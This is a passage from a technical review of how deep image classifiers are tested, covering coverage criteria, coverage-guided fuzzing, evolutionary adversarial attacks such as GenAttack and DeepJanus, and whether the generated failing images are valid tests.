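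Other tools use the output layer deliberately. Odena and Goodfellow often needed only the final scores, and Vekariya and colleagues compute all their surprise measures from the final layer. They also test latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which two of them had proposed earlier with other colleagues. It requires only the average training vector of each class, the class centre:

LSCD of class i = average distance of the class-i tests from the centre of class i

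The overall value is the average over the classes. This measure has the same weakness as the unmodified NLC, which is that adding a test can lower it. For example, two tests at distances of 4 and 6 average 5, and adding a test at distance 2 lowers the average to 4.

### How quickly neuron coverage fills up

Odena and Goodfellow cite a result from Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images took a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage. If so few ordinary images are enough, further tests can add almost no coverage. But Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through their three digit classifiers and reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% neuron coverage.

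Different thresholds probably explain much of the gap. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage at four thresholds, using sets of 100 unmodified images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. For ResNet56, which classifies small photographs, it fell from 95% to 1.3%. A tester can therefore make high neuron coverage nearly trivial or nearly impossible to reach by changing the threshold. Yuan and colleagues complain that earlier work gives little guidance on how to choose it.

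*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that testing found further misbehaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%. Full neuron coverage therefore doesn't show that testing is complete, but coverage could still be a useful guide early in a search.

### Coverage or attack?

Much of the early support for coverage came from adversarial examples. DeepGauge added adversarial images to a test set and found that coverage rose on most of its criteria. This shows only that images that cause failures raise coverage, while a fuzzer relies on the reverse, that images that raise coverage lead to failures.

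In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues attribute the failures found by coverage-guided testing to its search for adversarial images rather than to coverage. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide the space of activations very finely. Adversarial examples exist throughout that space, while natural images occupy little of it, so a search designed to produce adversarial images will both find many failures and reach high coverage. DeepXplore, for example, directly pushes one network away from the correct label, so it would probably find failures even without its coverage term.

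Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without its coverage term, but they judged the benefit by the diversity of the failing images, measured as average pixel distance from the seed. Harel-Canada and colleagues summarise the result as coverage tending to increase pixel distance. Images that differ more from their seed may still fail for the same reason, so this is weak evidence that coverage finds more faults.

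Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the question more directly. They took two standard gradient-based attacks and added a term to each that rewards even activation across a layer, which makes inactive neurons fire. Simplified, the attack then minimises

c × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the activations)

where c sets the weight of the attack. A larger λ puts more emphasis on coverage. The experiments covered six classifiers and two steering networks, with thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Varying λ and other settings produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, and the researchers then calculated how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network.

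Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 combinations. The correlation was strongly positive (0.7 or above) in only two of them and negative in 33. Both strongly positive results came from one digit classifier under one attack, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.75 at the middle thresholds. With the threshold at 0, the same classifier and attack gave −0.67, so whether coverage appeared to help or harm depended on the threshold.

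Coverage correlated no better with the other two qualities they measured. Its correlation with how natural the images looked, according to two standard statistical scores, was strongly positive in one of 64 results and negative in 44. Its correlation with how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the possible labels was strongly positive in three results and negative in 21.

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 53% to 35% as λ, the weight on the coverage term, rose from 0 to 1 to 100,000. Some of this fall is built into the method, because a stronger coverage term leaves the attack term with less influence. The method also raises coverage by pulling activations towards the layer's average, which a fuzzer does not do. The study gives good reason not to add neuron coverage to a gradient attack that already works, but it is weaker evidence on whether coverage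 can help a fuzzer that mutates images at random, without a gradient. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

These results concern neuron coverage, and newer criteria may do better. Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024), describe the most influential neurons in words, such as the visual feature each responds to. Their method favours mutants whose descriptions differ most from those of the original image, and they report 21.4% to 61.2% more failures than with the best of 12 existing criteria. Yuan and colleagues report that a fuzzer guided by NLC also exposes more errors, and more varied ones.

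Vekariya and colleagues cite earlier work, including their own, in which measures like surprise coverage and LSCD approximated a test set's mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged copies of a network that the test set exposes. The mutation score is better evidence than a count of adversarial images because the deliberate faults don't come from the same kind of search as the tests. But a measure that is useful for grading finished test sets may still be a poor guide for producing new ones.

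It is also hard to judge coverage criteria without knowing which test set is better. Yuan and colleagues assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than a smaller set of images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the predictions, and only NLC scored the ordinary set higher. Kim and colleagues questioned this assumption using 101 damaged networks. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the slightly altered images exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that the ordinary ones are.

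### Guided search against unguided search

A tester can find out whether coverage guidance helps by running the same search with and without it, on the same budget. Several of the studies make this comparison.

| Study and target | Version without coverage | Same budget? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odena and Goodfellow, "not a number" | Random search | Unclear; 100,000 samples per random run | Guided search succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, random in none |
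| Odena and Goodfellow, rounding to 16 bits | Random search | Yes, same number of mutations | Guided search succeeded for 70% of seeds, random found nothing new |
| Odena and Goodfellow, small text generator | Random search | Yes, 24 hours each | Guided search produced 6 of 10 banned words, random produced 1 |
| Xie and colleagues, LeNet-4 | Random testing | Yes, 2,000 iterations each | 2,096 errors with DeepHunter's rule, 390 with random testing |
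| Harel-Canada and colleagues, eight networks | Same attacks with λ at 0 | Same number of images per test set | 65% success without the coverage term, 35% to 53% with it |

The fuzzers did better with coverage, while the gradient attacks did worse. A gradient attack already computes which direction leads to a failure, so coverage can only steer it away from that direction. A fuzzer that mutates inputs at random has no such information, so even a crude signal may help.

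Some of the fuzzers' advantage may come from having a queue at all, rather than from using coverage to fill it. A queue lets small changes build up over several rounds, which random testing can't do if it always returns to the original seeds. Odena and Goodfellow describe their baseline only as random search, so it is unclear whether it mutated its own mutants. If it didn't, a fairer baseline would keep the same number of mutants, chosen at random. DeepHunter's results fit this explanation, because switching queue rules alone changed the number of errors about threefold.

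### The 84 runs of FuzzInsight

Vekariya and colleagues compared criteria on a larger scale, testing every combination of seven criteria, three rules for choosing seeds and four image collections, for a total of 84 set-ups. The criteria were neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage, the three versions of surprise coverage, and LSCD. The collections were MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 15,000 iterations and could draw on every test image that the network classified correctly, from 7,400 images for CIFAR-100 to 24,166 for SVHN. The mutations imitated changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

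The criteria differed widely in running time. Averaged over the four datasets, LSCD took 128 minutes, likelihood-based surprise 148 and Mahalanobis surprise 152. Neuron coverage took about 18.6 hours, and k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took 52.5 hours on average and six and a half days on CIFAR-100. The faster criteria are computed from the final layer only, while the slower ones are computed from every neuron.

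The size of the gap may also depend on how the criteria are coded. Yuan and colleagues found that the published code for earlier criteria mostly used slow loops, and that calculating coverage took up over 80% of testing time. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster. Vekariya and colleagues expect their ranking to hold on any hardware, but better code could speed up some criteria far more than others.

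In other respects, the criteria produced similar results. Vekariya and colleagues measured the coverage of the failing images from each run under all the criteria, including those that had not guided the run. For neuron coverage, the figures include these:

| Collection | Ordinary test set | Failing images, guided by neuron coverage | Failing images, guided by LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69.5% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
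| SVHN | 57.5% | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| GTSRB | 52.2% | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% |

On all four collections, guiding the search by LSCD produced higher neuron coverage than guiding it by neuron coverage itself. The rules for keeping mutants may explain this. Under neuron coverage, a mutant had to activate a neuron that no earlier input had activated, which became rare. Under LSCD, it only had to lie further from the centre of its true class than its parent did. Many more mutants could meet that condition, and moving away from the true class also moved them towards a wrong label. The surprise criteria used a similar rule, under which a mutant had to be more surprising than its parent but didn't have to fill an empty bucket. In these runs, LSCD and surprise worked more like a genetic algorithm's fitness function than like coverage.

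The results also include a clear case in which image sets with more failures have lower coverage. On SVHN, the network classifies 93% of the ordinary test set correctly, and that set has a distance-based surprise coverage of 85.9%. The sets made up entirely of failing images reach only 47.9% to 60.9%. GTSRB shows the same pattern. Surprise coverage is higher when inputs are spread across all levels of surprise, and failing images probably cluster at some of them.

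All 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, so the experiment has no unguided control. The similar outcomes could mean that all seven criteria are good guides, or that the mutations are mainly responsible for the results and coverage adds little. FuzzInsight can't distinguish between these explanations, but its results give a tester who intends to use coverage little reason to choose the slow criteria. FuzzInsight recommends LSCD, which two of the researchers helped to devise, but LSCD's lead over the two fast surprise criteria is small, and on SVHN likelihood-based surprise was two minutes faster.

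The rule for choosing seeds made a bigger difference. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of available seeds that led to at least one failing image. Their rule, Equalized Sampling, skips a seed once the fuzzer has mutated it and its descendants more than 100 times. With this rule, an average of 78% of seeds led to a failing image, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's rule and 7% for TensorFuzz's. Setting the cap anywhere between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point.

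TensorFuzz's low figure is almost a direct result of how it picks images. In the version tested here, the fuzzer picks at random from six images, five of which are the newest in the queue. Only one pick in six, or about 2,500 per run, can come from the rest of the queue, and many of those picks are mutants of seeds it has already used.

Equalized Sampling did much worse on SVHN (49%) than on CIFAR-100 (99%). Vekariya and colleagues suggest this is because many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage. The length of the runs may also matter, since 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of SVHN's 24,166 seeds if each iteration mutates one seed.

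## How do genetic algorithms find failing images?

A genetic algorithm can search for failures directly because in image testing its fitness function usually measures how close the network is to giving a wrong label.

### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, wanted to make a classifier give an image a particular wrong label, called the target, without changing any pixel by more than a bound δ. Their attack uses only the probabilities that the classifier returns:

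1. Create a population of candidates. Each one is the original image plus a random change to every pixel, between −δ and δ.
2. Query the classifier once for each candidate and calculate its fitness.
3. Stop if the fittest candidate gets the target label. Otherwise, copy it unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each remaining place, pick two parents at random, with probability proportional to e^(fitness/τ).
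5. Take each pixel of the child from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. With probability ρ for each pixel, add a random amount between −αδ and αδ (mutation).
7. Move any pixel that has left the bound back to its edge (clipping), and return to step 2 when the new generation is complete.

The fitness function is

fitness(x) = log(probability of the target) − log(total probability of all other labels)

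The fitness score rises when the target label gains probability, even if another label is still far more probable, so selection can favour images that have made partial progress. A lower temperature τ makes selection favour the fittest candidates more strongly.

Large populations explore more widely, but every candidate requires a query in every generation. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images and chose a population of six.

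ImageNet photographs needed two further changes, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. The attack evolved a smaller grid of changes and enlarged it to fit the image, so that one number altered several neighbouring pixels. It also reduced the mutation settings whenever progress stalled:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ)

Here k is the number of times the best fitness has gone 100 steps in a row without improving. After five such stalls, ρ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.30 and α from 0.4 to 0.24, so the search moves from large, frequent mutations to smaller, rarer ones. Together, the two changes cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers kept ρ at 0.05 and α at 1.

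### One generation by hand

Take a toy classifier with two labels, "3" and "8", and an image of a 3 with four pixels, each at a brightness of 0.5. The target is "8", and the network's weights happen to give

fitness = 5(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) − 1

The original image has a fitness of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27% for "8". The bound δ is 0.1, the temperature is 0.5, and there are four candidates.

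| Candidate | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08, −0.04, −0.06, +0.02 | −0.80 | 34% |
| B | −0.05, +0.03, +0.09, −0.07 | −0.60 | 51% |
| C | +0.02, +0.06, −0.03, +0.05 | −1.60 | 7% |
| D | −0.09, −0.02, +0.01, +0.04 | −1.50 | 8% |

B is the fittest, so it passes unchanged into the next generation, but the classifier still gives "8" a probability of only 35%. Suppose the draw for the next place picks A and B as parents. The table shows their child at each step, with α set to 1 and fitness included for illustration.

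| Step | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover takes pixels 1 and 4 from A, 2 and 3 from B | +0.08, +0.03, +0.09, +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Mutation adds 0.04 to pixel 3 and subtracts 0.09 from pixel 4 | +0.08, +0.03, +0.13, −0.07 | +0.25 |
| Clipping moves pixel 3 back to the bound | +0.08, +0.03, +0.10, −0.07 | +0.10 |

The child combines A's useful change to pixel 1 with B's useful change to pixel 3. Its final fitness corresponds to a 52% probability for "8", so the search will stop when it evaluates the next generation.

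The published crossover formula has an odd property. It takes each pixel from the first parent with probability

fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂)

Fitness is negative while the target has less than half the probability, and when both parents have negative fitness, this ratio favours the weaker one. In the example, A would have a 57% chance of supplying each pixel, although B is fitter. Selection still favours fit parents, so the formula probably slows the search without making it fail.

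### How much it saved, and compared with what

Alzantot and colleagues wanted to improve on ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries. ZOO nudges one number in the image up and down and compares the two outputs to estimate the slope for that number. A full gradient for one ImageNet photograph would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates the slope for only a few numbers at a time.

| Test images | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
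|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

GenAttack needed about 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it needed about 236 times fewer, but the median query counts cover only successful attacks, and ZOO succeeded on 18% of the images.

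These ratios are large in large part because ZOO was inefficient. Two attacks from the same period estimated gradients with far fewer queries by slightly changing many values at once. On the same ImageNet classifier, one by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 14,737 queries under the same bound, and AutoZOOM needed 13,099, though it changed some pixels much more. GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries than the first and 15% fewer than the second. Most of its saving over ZOO therefore came from no longer examining pixels one by one, which a good gradient estimate also achieves, and comparatively little came from evolution.

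### Changing a single pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) also uses evolutionary search, but changes only one pixel, by any amount. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

They used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones:

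child = r₁ + 0.5 × (r₂ − r₃)

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are randomly chosen candidates. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets but calls this the usual formula, which subtracts.) If their red values are 200, 120 and 60, the child's is 230. Each child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't quickly take over the population. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, one attack can take about 40,000 queries.

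The abstract reports success on 68% of CIFAR-10 images, but these came from a version of the test set distributed by the data-science site Kaggle, in which many images are already rotated, blurred or otherwise damaged. On the original CIFAR-10 images, under a more restricted attack, success rates were 23%, 35% and 31% for three networks. On ImageNet the rate was 16%, and the wrong label had an average confidence of only 23%. The 68% figure partly reflects the damaged images, but it is still surprising that changing a single pixel can change the label of a sizeable minority of clean images.

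A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), changed five pixels and used a fitness function that included the size of the change. The average change was 19 brightness levels per colour channel, so the altered pixels were harder to notice.

### Images that show nothing

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to maximise a classifier's confidence in some label, without using an original image or requiring the result to resemble anything. These "fooling images" differ from the usual adversarial examples because they have no correct label to preserve. The error is that the classifier confidently recognises an object that people cannot see in the image.

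The researchers encoded the pictures in two ways. The direct encoding gave each pixel its own numbers, which started as random noise. The indirect encoding evolved a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A single change to that network could affect the whole picture, so this encoding tended to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

On MNIST, both encodings produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the classifier's median confidence in directly encoded images was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. For indirectly encoded images, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Some of these images showed part of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, so the classifier seems to have relied on such parts more than on the object's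 overall shape.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images for all 1,000 classes at once using an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which kept the best image found so far for each class. In every round, it mutated one of these images and tested the result against all the classes, so an image evolved towards one kind of lizard could become the best image for another. The researchers also produced fooling images by following the gradient, so evolution wasn't essential.

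### Several objectives at once

A tester often wants a failing image to meet several goals, such as both a confident error and a small change. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, combine these two in one fitness function, with a parameter that weights the size of the change. They start from noise of varied strength, density and grain, and report success rates comparable with white-box attacks. However, they also describe taking part of the starting population from white-box attacks. If they did so for these results, the comparison isn't purely black-box.

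A combined score requires the tester to decide in advance how much confidence is worth how much change. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for several objectives, avoids this. It says that one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Consider three images:

| Image | Confidence in the wrong label | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|
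| P | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other. NSGA-II ranks undominated candidates first and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded regions. This gives the tester a range of trade-offs to choose from.

*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to coverage. Each candidate specifies which regions of an image to alter, whether to change the contrast, blur or brightness of each, and by how much. The search maximises k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together, using a modified version of SPEA2, another algorithm of this type. The paper reports coverage gains of about 12% on VGG16, a large image classifier, and about 40% on the small LeNet networks.

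Li and colleagues justify the approach by saying that the criteria conflict. They do conflict for a single image, which can't push a neuron both inside and outside its training range, but not for a whole test set, where different images can do each. Strong activation coverage also counts half of what boundary coverage counts, so those two mostly rise together. As with the single criteria, higher coverage need not mean more faults.

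### Pairs on either side of the boundary

All these searches can return many images from one small region. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool meant to trace the whole boundary between correct and wrong behaviour. It evolves pairs of similar images, one that the network labels correctly and one that it mislabels.

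DeepJanus changes the shape of a digit instead of its pixels. It converts an MNIST image into a set of smooth curves, moves one of the points that control them, and redraws the result as a 28-by-28 image. A mutated 5 therefore looks like a differently written 5, although it can become illegible if the points move too far.

The search uses NSGA-II with two fitness functions. The first rewards pairs that are unlike earlier finds but have similar members:

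f₁ = distance to the nearest stored pair − k × distance between the two members

The second measures how close the pair is to the boundary. Let the margin m of an image be the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label, so that a negative margin means an error. Then

f₂ = m₁ × m₂ if this is positive, and −1 otherwise

and the search tries to make f₂ small. Margins of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.18, margins of 0.6 and 0.05 give 0.03, and margins of 0.6 and −0.1 give −1, which means that the pair straddles the boundary. Two wrong images have a positive product, so the search gains nothing by pushing both deep into failure.

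The tool adds a straddling pair to an archive if it is far enough from every stored pair. Otherwise, the pair replaces its nearest neighbour in the archive only if its own two members are closer together than the neighbour's. The tool also replaces some weak candidates with new ones made from seeds that have not yet led to a stored pair.

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times on each of two digit classifiers, one with 99.1% accuracy and one with 84.3%. They measured how far the failing images lay from a standard 5 in a computer font. The average distance was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the worse one. The difference is statistically reliable but small, probably because most of the distance is the gap between handwriting and the font. With DLFuzz, which follows the gradient, there was no reliable difference between the classifiers.

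People noticed the contrast more easily. In 77 of 100 comparisons, both judges found the failing image from the weaker classifier easier to read, while both chose the one from the better classifier in only 4. The total seems to include ten attention checks with an obvious answer, but removing them would not change the conclusion. Looking at boundary images is therefore a useful way to compare two classifiers, and it is more informative than the distance.

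### A map of failures

DeepJanus shows where the boundary lies, but the tester still has to work out what the failing images have in common. Quality-diversity search addresses this by keeping the best candidate for each combination of chosen features. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which kept the best image for each class in the fooling-image experiments. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the aim as illumination, or finding the best solution at every point of a user-defined space.

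Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, applied it to image testing. Their map of handwritten digits is a grid with, for example, stroke thickness along one side and slant along the other. DeepHyperion mutates digits in the same way as DeepJanus and uses the margin as its fitness, with lower values better:

1. Place a varied set of starting digits in the grid, keeping the one with the lowest margin in each cell.
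2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its digit.
3. Measure the new digit's features to find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if its margin is lower than the occupant's.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the cell for thin, left-leaning digits holds a 5 with a margin of 0.3. A mutant in that cell with a margin of 0.1 replaces it. Another mutant, with a margin of 0.6, is much further from a failure, but the tool keeps it if it lands in an empty cell. An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably discard it and lose a starting point for exploring that kind of digit.

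Three of the researchers chose the features by describing a sample of digits and agreeing on four. They then rated 600 more images on those features and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. Counting bright pixels was a fair measure of thickness (a correlation of 0.67), and the gaps between parts of the digit closely matched its discontinuity (0.90). The measure of slant was weaker, at 0.43. They found no formula that matched smoothness, so they dropped it.

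The experiments used a classifier with 99.8% accuracy and 5s as seeds. Each tool had one hour per run and 30 runs.

| Tool | Average number of failing images per run |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, slant and thickness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and thickness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, slant and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

The totals exaggerate DeepHyperion's lead. A map had at most 625 cells (25 by 25), so most of the 7,292 images must have shared a cell with others. DeepJanus rejects near-duplicates, which keeps its count low. A fairer measure is the number of cells that contain a failure, and DeepHyperion led on this too, with more than 100 on every map. On the map of slant and thickness, it led the next tool by more than 250 cells. Even this measure favours DeepHyperion, because it was the only tool searching for those features.

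The map also makes the failures easier to describe. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell if more than 80% of the digits generated there failed and the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate was above 65%. With the usual 95% interval, 18 failures out of 20 would qualify, but 9 out of 10 would not. Thin, left-leaning digits stood out.

The search repeatedly mutates the digit closest to failure in each cell, so the resulting digits fail far more often than typical handwriting would. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often the classifier would fail on ordinary thin, left-leaning 5s. Testers can use the map to decide which kinds of digit to collect and check, but it covers only the features someone thought to measure.

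### Searching inside an image generator

More recent work has moved the search into a generative model's latent space, the compact set of numbers from which the model produces an image. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved 100 numbers for each MNIST digit and 80 for each CIFAR-10 picture. A generator turned these numbers into an image of a requested class, and a classifier labelled it. Each image is new, so there is no original to stay close to, and the requested class serves as the correct label.

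They compared two fitness functions, both of which the search maximises:

f₁ = 1 − highest probability

f₂ = (1 − gap between the two highest probabilities) + (1 − probability of the requested class)

The first rewards general uncertainty. The second also rewards moving away from the requested class. On digits, 35% of the images generated with the second counted as attacks, compared with 24% for the first. On CIFAR-10, the best rate was 75%.

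Neither function specifically rewards confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a requested 3 a probability of 0.95 for "8" and 0.03 for "3", f₂ is 1.05. With 0.50 for "8" and 0.48 for "3", f₂ is 1.50, so the search selects for the near-tie. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count predictions in which the top two labels are almost level as attacks, so some of the successes may still be labelled correctly. Their success rates are shares of all generated images, so they can't be compared with GenAttack's, which are shares of seed images.

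### When evolution is worth its cost

If the tester has the weights and every step is differentiable, following the gradient is usually a better way to find a failure than using a genetic algorithm, which has to discover useful changes by trial and error. In the experiments by Alzantot and colleagues, a standard gradient attack succeeded on 100% of images from all three collections, and GenAttack matched this on two of them. Zhang and Sui's 2026 batch fuzzer also relies heavily on gradient steps.

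Genetic algorithms become more attractive when part of the system has no usable gradient. Some defences, for example, compress each image as a JPEG or reduce its number of brightness levels before classifying it. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on 89% of images protected by JPEG compression and 95% of those with reduced brightness levels, while ZOO succeeded on 0% and 8% respectively. GenAttack's JPEG result used a limit on changes to the image three times looser than usual. A tester who knows about such a defence can often get round it by ignoring it when calculating the gradient, so genetic algorithms have the clearest advantage when the defence is hidden.

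Randomness in a defence increases the number of queries a genetic search needs. Against a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, GenAttack had to average 32 queries to score each candidate. It succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and needed a median of about 188,000 queries, compared with 804 for the undefended network. Like other genetic searches, GenAttack also needs graded output, not just a label.

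Diversity is the other good reason to use evolution. A gradient attack moves each seed towards a nearby failure, so the tester can vary the results mainly by changing the seeds. MAP-Elites can preserve unusual candidates that are not yet failures, but it needs many evaluations. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) puts the typical number for robot movements at a few million. That many is practical for a digit classifier that takes milliseconds per image, but much less so for a simulated car that takes minutes per test. Zohdinasab and colleagues allowed ten hours instead of one for each simulated-car run.

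## Are the failing images valid tests?

Most of the failure counts reported so far rest on the assumption that a changed image still deserves its seed's label. It can only deserve that label if it is valid, meaning that a knowledgeable person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid test for an animal classifier. A valid image can still lose its seed's label, as when a tool changes a house number 5 until people read it as a 1. An image can also be valid without looking realistic. A dog recoloured bright blue is still easy to recognise as a dog.

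Mutations that change an image's correct label cause false alarms. If a house number 5 is altered so that it looks like a 1, and the classifier labels it 1, the classifier is right, but the tool records an error because it compares the output with the seed image's label, 5.

### Why a search can leave the task

A function that calculates square roots can reject a negative number, but a classifier has no such check, as Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). It accepts any array of numbers of the right shape and always returns one of its labels, so an animal classifier will label a car as some animal.

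There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and almost all of them look like static. Nothing keeps a search guided only by the network among the few that look like digits. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) demonstrated this with a search that started from random numbers and changed one at a time, keeping changes that brought the image closer to a chosen level of surprise. The search produced noise when the numbers were pixels, but it produced something that looked like a digit, with the same fitness, when they were the latent numbers of an image generator trained on digits. The researchers judged the results by eye, so this illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

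### What people saw in the failing images

Riccio and Tonella measured whether failing images were valid by showing people failures from five tools. DeepXplore (modified to test a single network) and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations search inside image generators, and DeepJanus changes the curves that make up a digit. Each tool produced 100 failing images for the digit 5 in MNIST and 100 for the same digit in SVHN. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for the "pizza" class in ImageNet. The researchers left DeepJanus out because they found no good way to describe complex photographs with curves.

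The 220 assessors came from Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Two assessors judged each image, either choosing a label or marking the image as not belonging to the task. The study discarded images on which they disagreed. The table's last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of the remaining images that were valid and still showed the seed's class, and so were real errors by the classifier.

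| Collection | Tool | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 8% |
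| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tools produced images that no longer matched their labels more often than they produced invalid images. This was clearest with SINVAD's house numbers, where 67 of the 74 images looked like house numbers but only 6 of them still looked like a 5. Some images were invalid because DeepXplore's lighting changes turned digits almost entirely white or black, and others because DeepJanus's curves, designed for MNIST, turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines.

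The SVHN figures probably exaggerate the damage. DLFuzz's changes are hard to see, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. SVHN images are small and blurry and sometimes include neighbouring digits, and the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of them. The study reports no comparison with unaltered images, so there is no way to separate damage done by the tools from the difficulty of reading the originals. It used only one class per collection, and the ImageNet percentages rest on at most 20 images per tool.

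The failing digits DeepJanus found for the better of its two classifiers were harder to read than those it found for the other, probably because a search has to change a digit more to make a strong classifier fail.

### Letting a program check validity

Paying people to check every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check with a variational autoencoder, or VAE. This is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of latent numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. A VAE trained on the classifier's training images rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A simple measure of its reconstruction error is

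error(x) = average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all pixels i

where x̂ is the rebuilt image. The validator rejects x if the error exceeds a threshold.

Riccio and Tonella tested two validators of this kind, which set the threshold differently. SelfOracle fits a statistical curve to the errors on the training images and lets the tester choose what share of ordinary images to reject. Riccio and Tonella set this to 0.01%. DAIV, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, uses a related score that also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty. It needs a second collection of images from outside the task, which for MNIST was pictures of clothing, and it picks the threshold that best separates these from the task's own images.

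The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. But the assessors considered most of the images valid, so by the study's counts, a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them on 819 of 914 images, or 90%. SelfOracle agreed on 81% and DAIV on 70%.

The validators were also poor at catching invalid images. They did reject almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, but these included 46 that people could read. People judged 65 of the other images invalid. SelfOracle caught none of these, and DAIV caught 10.

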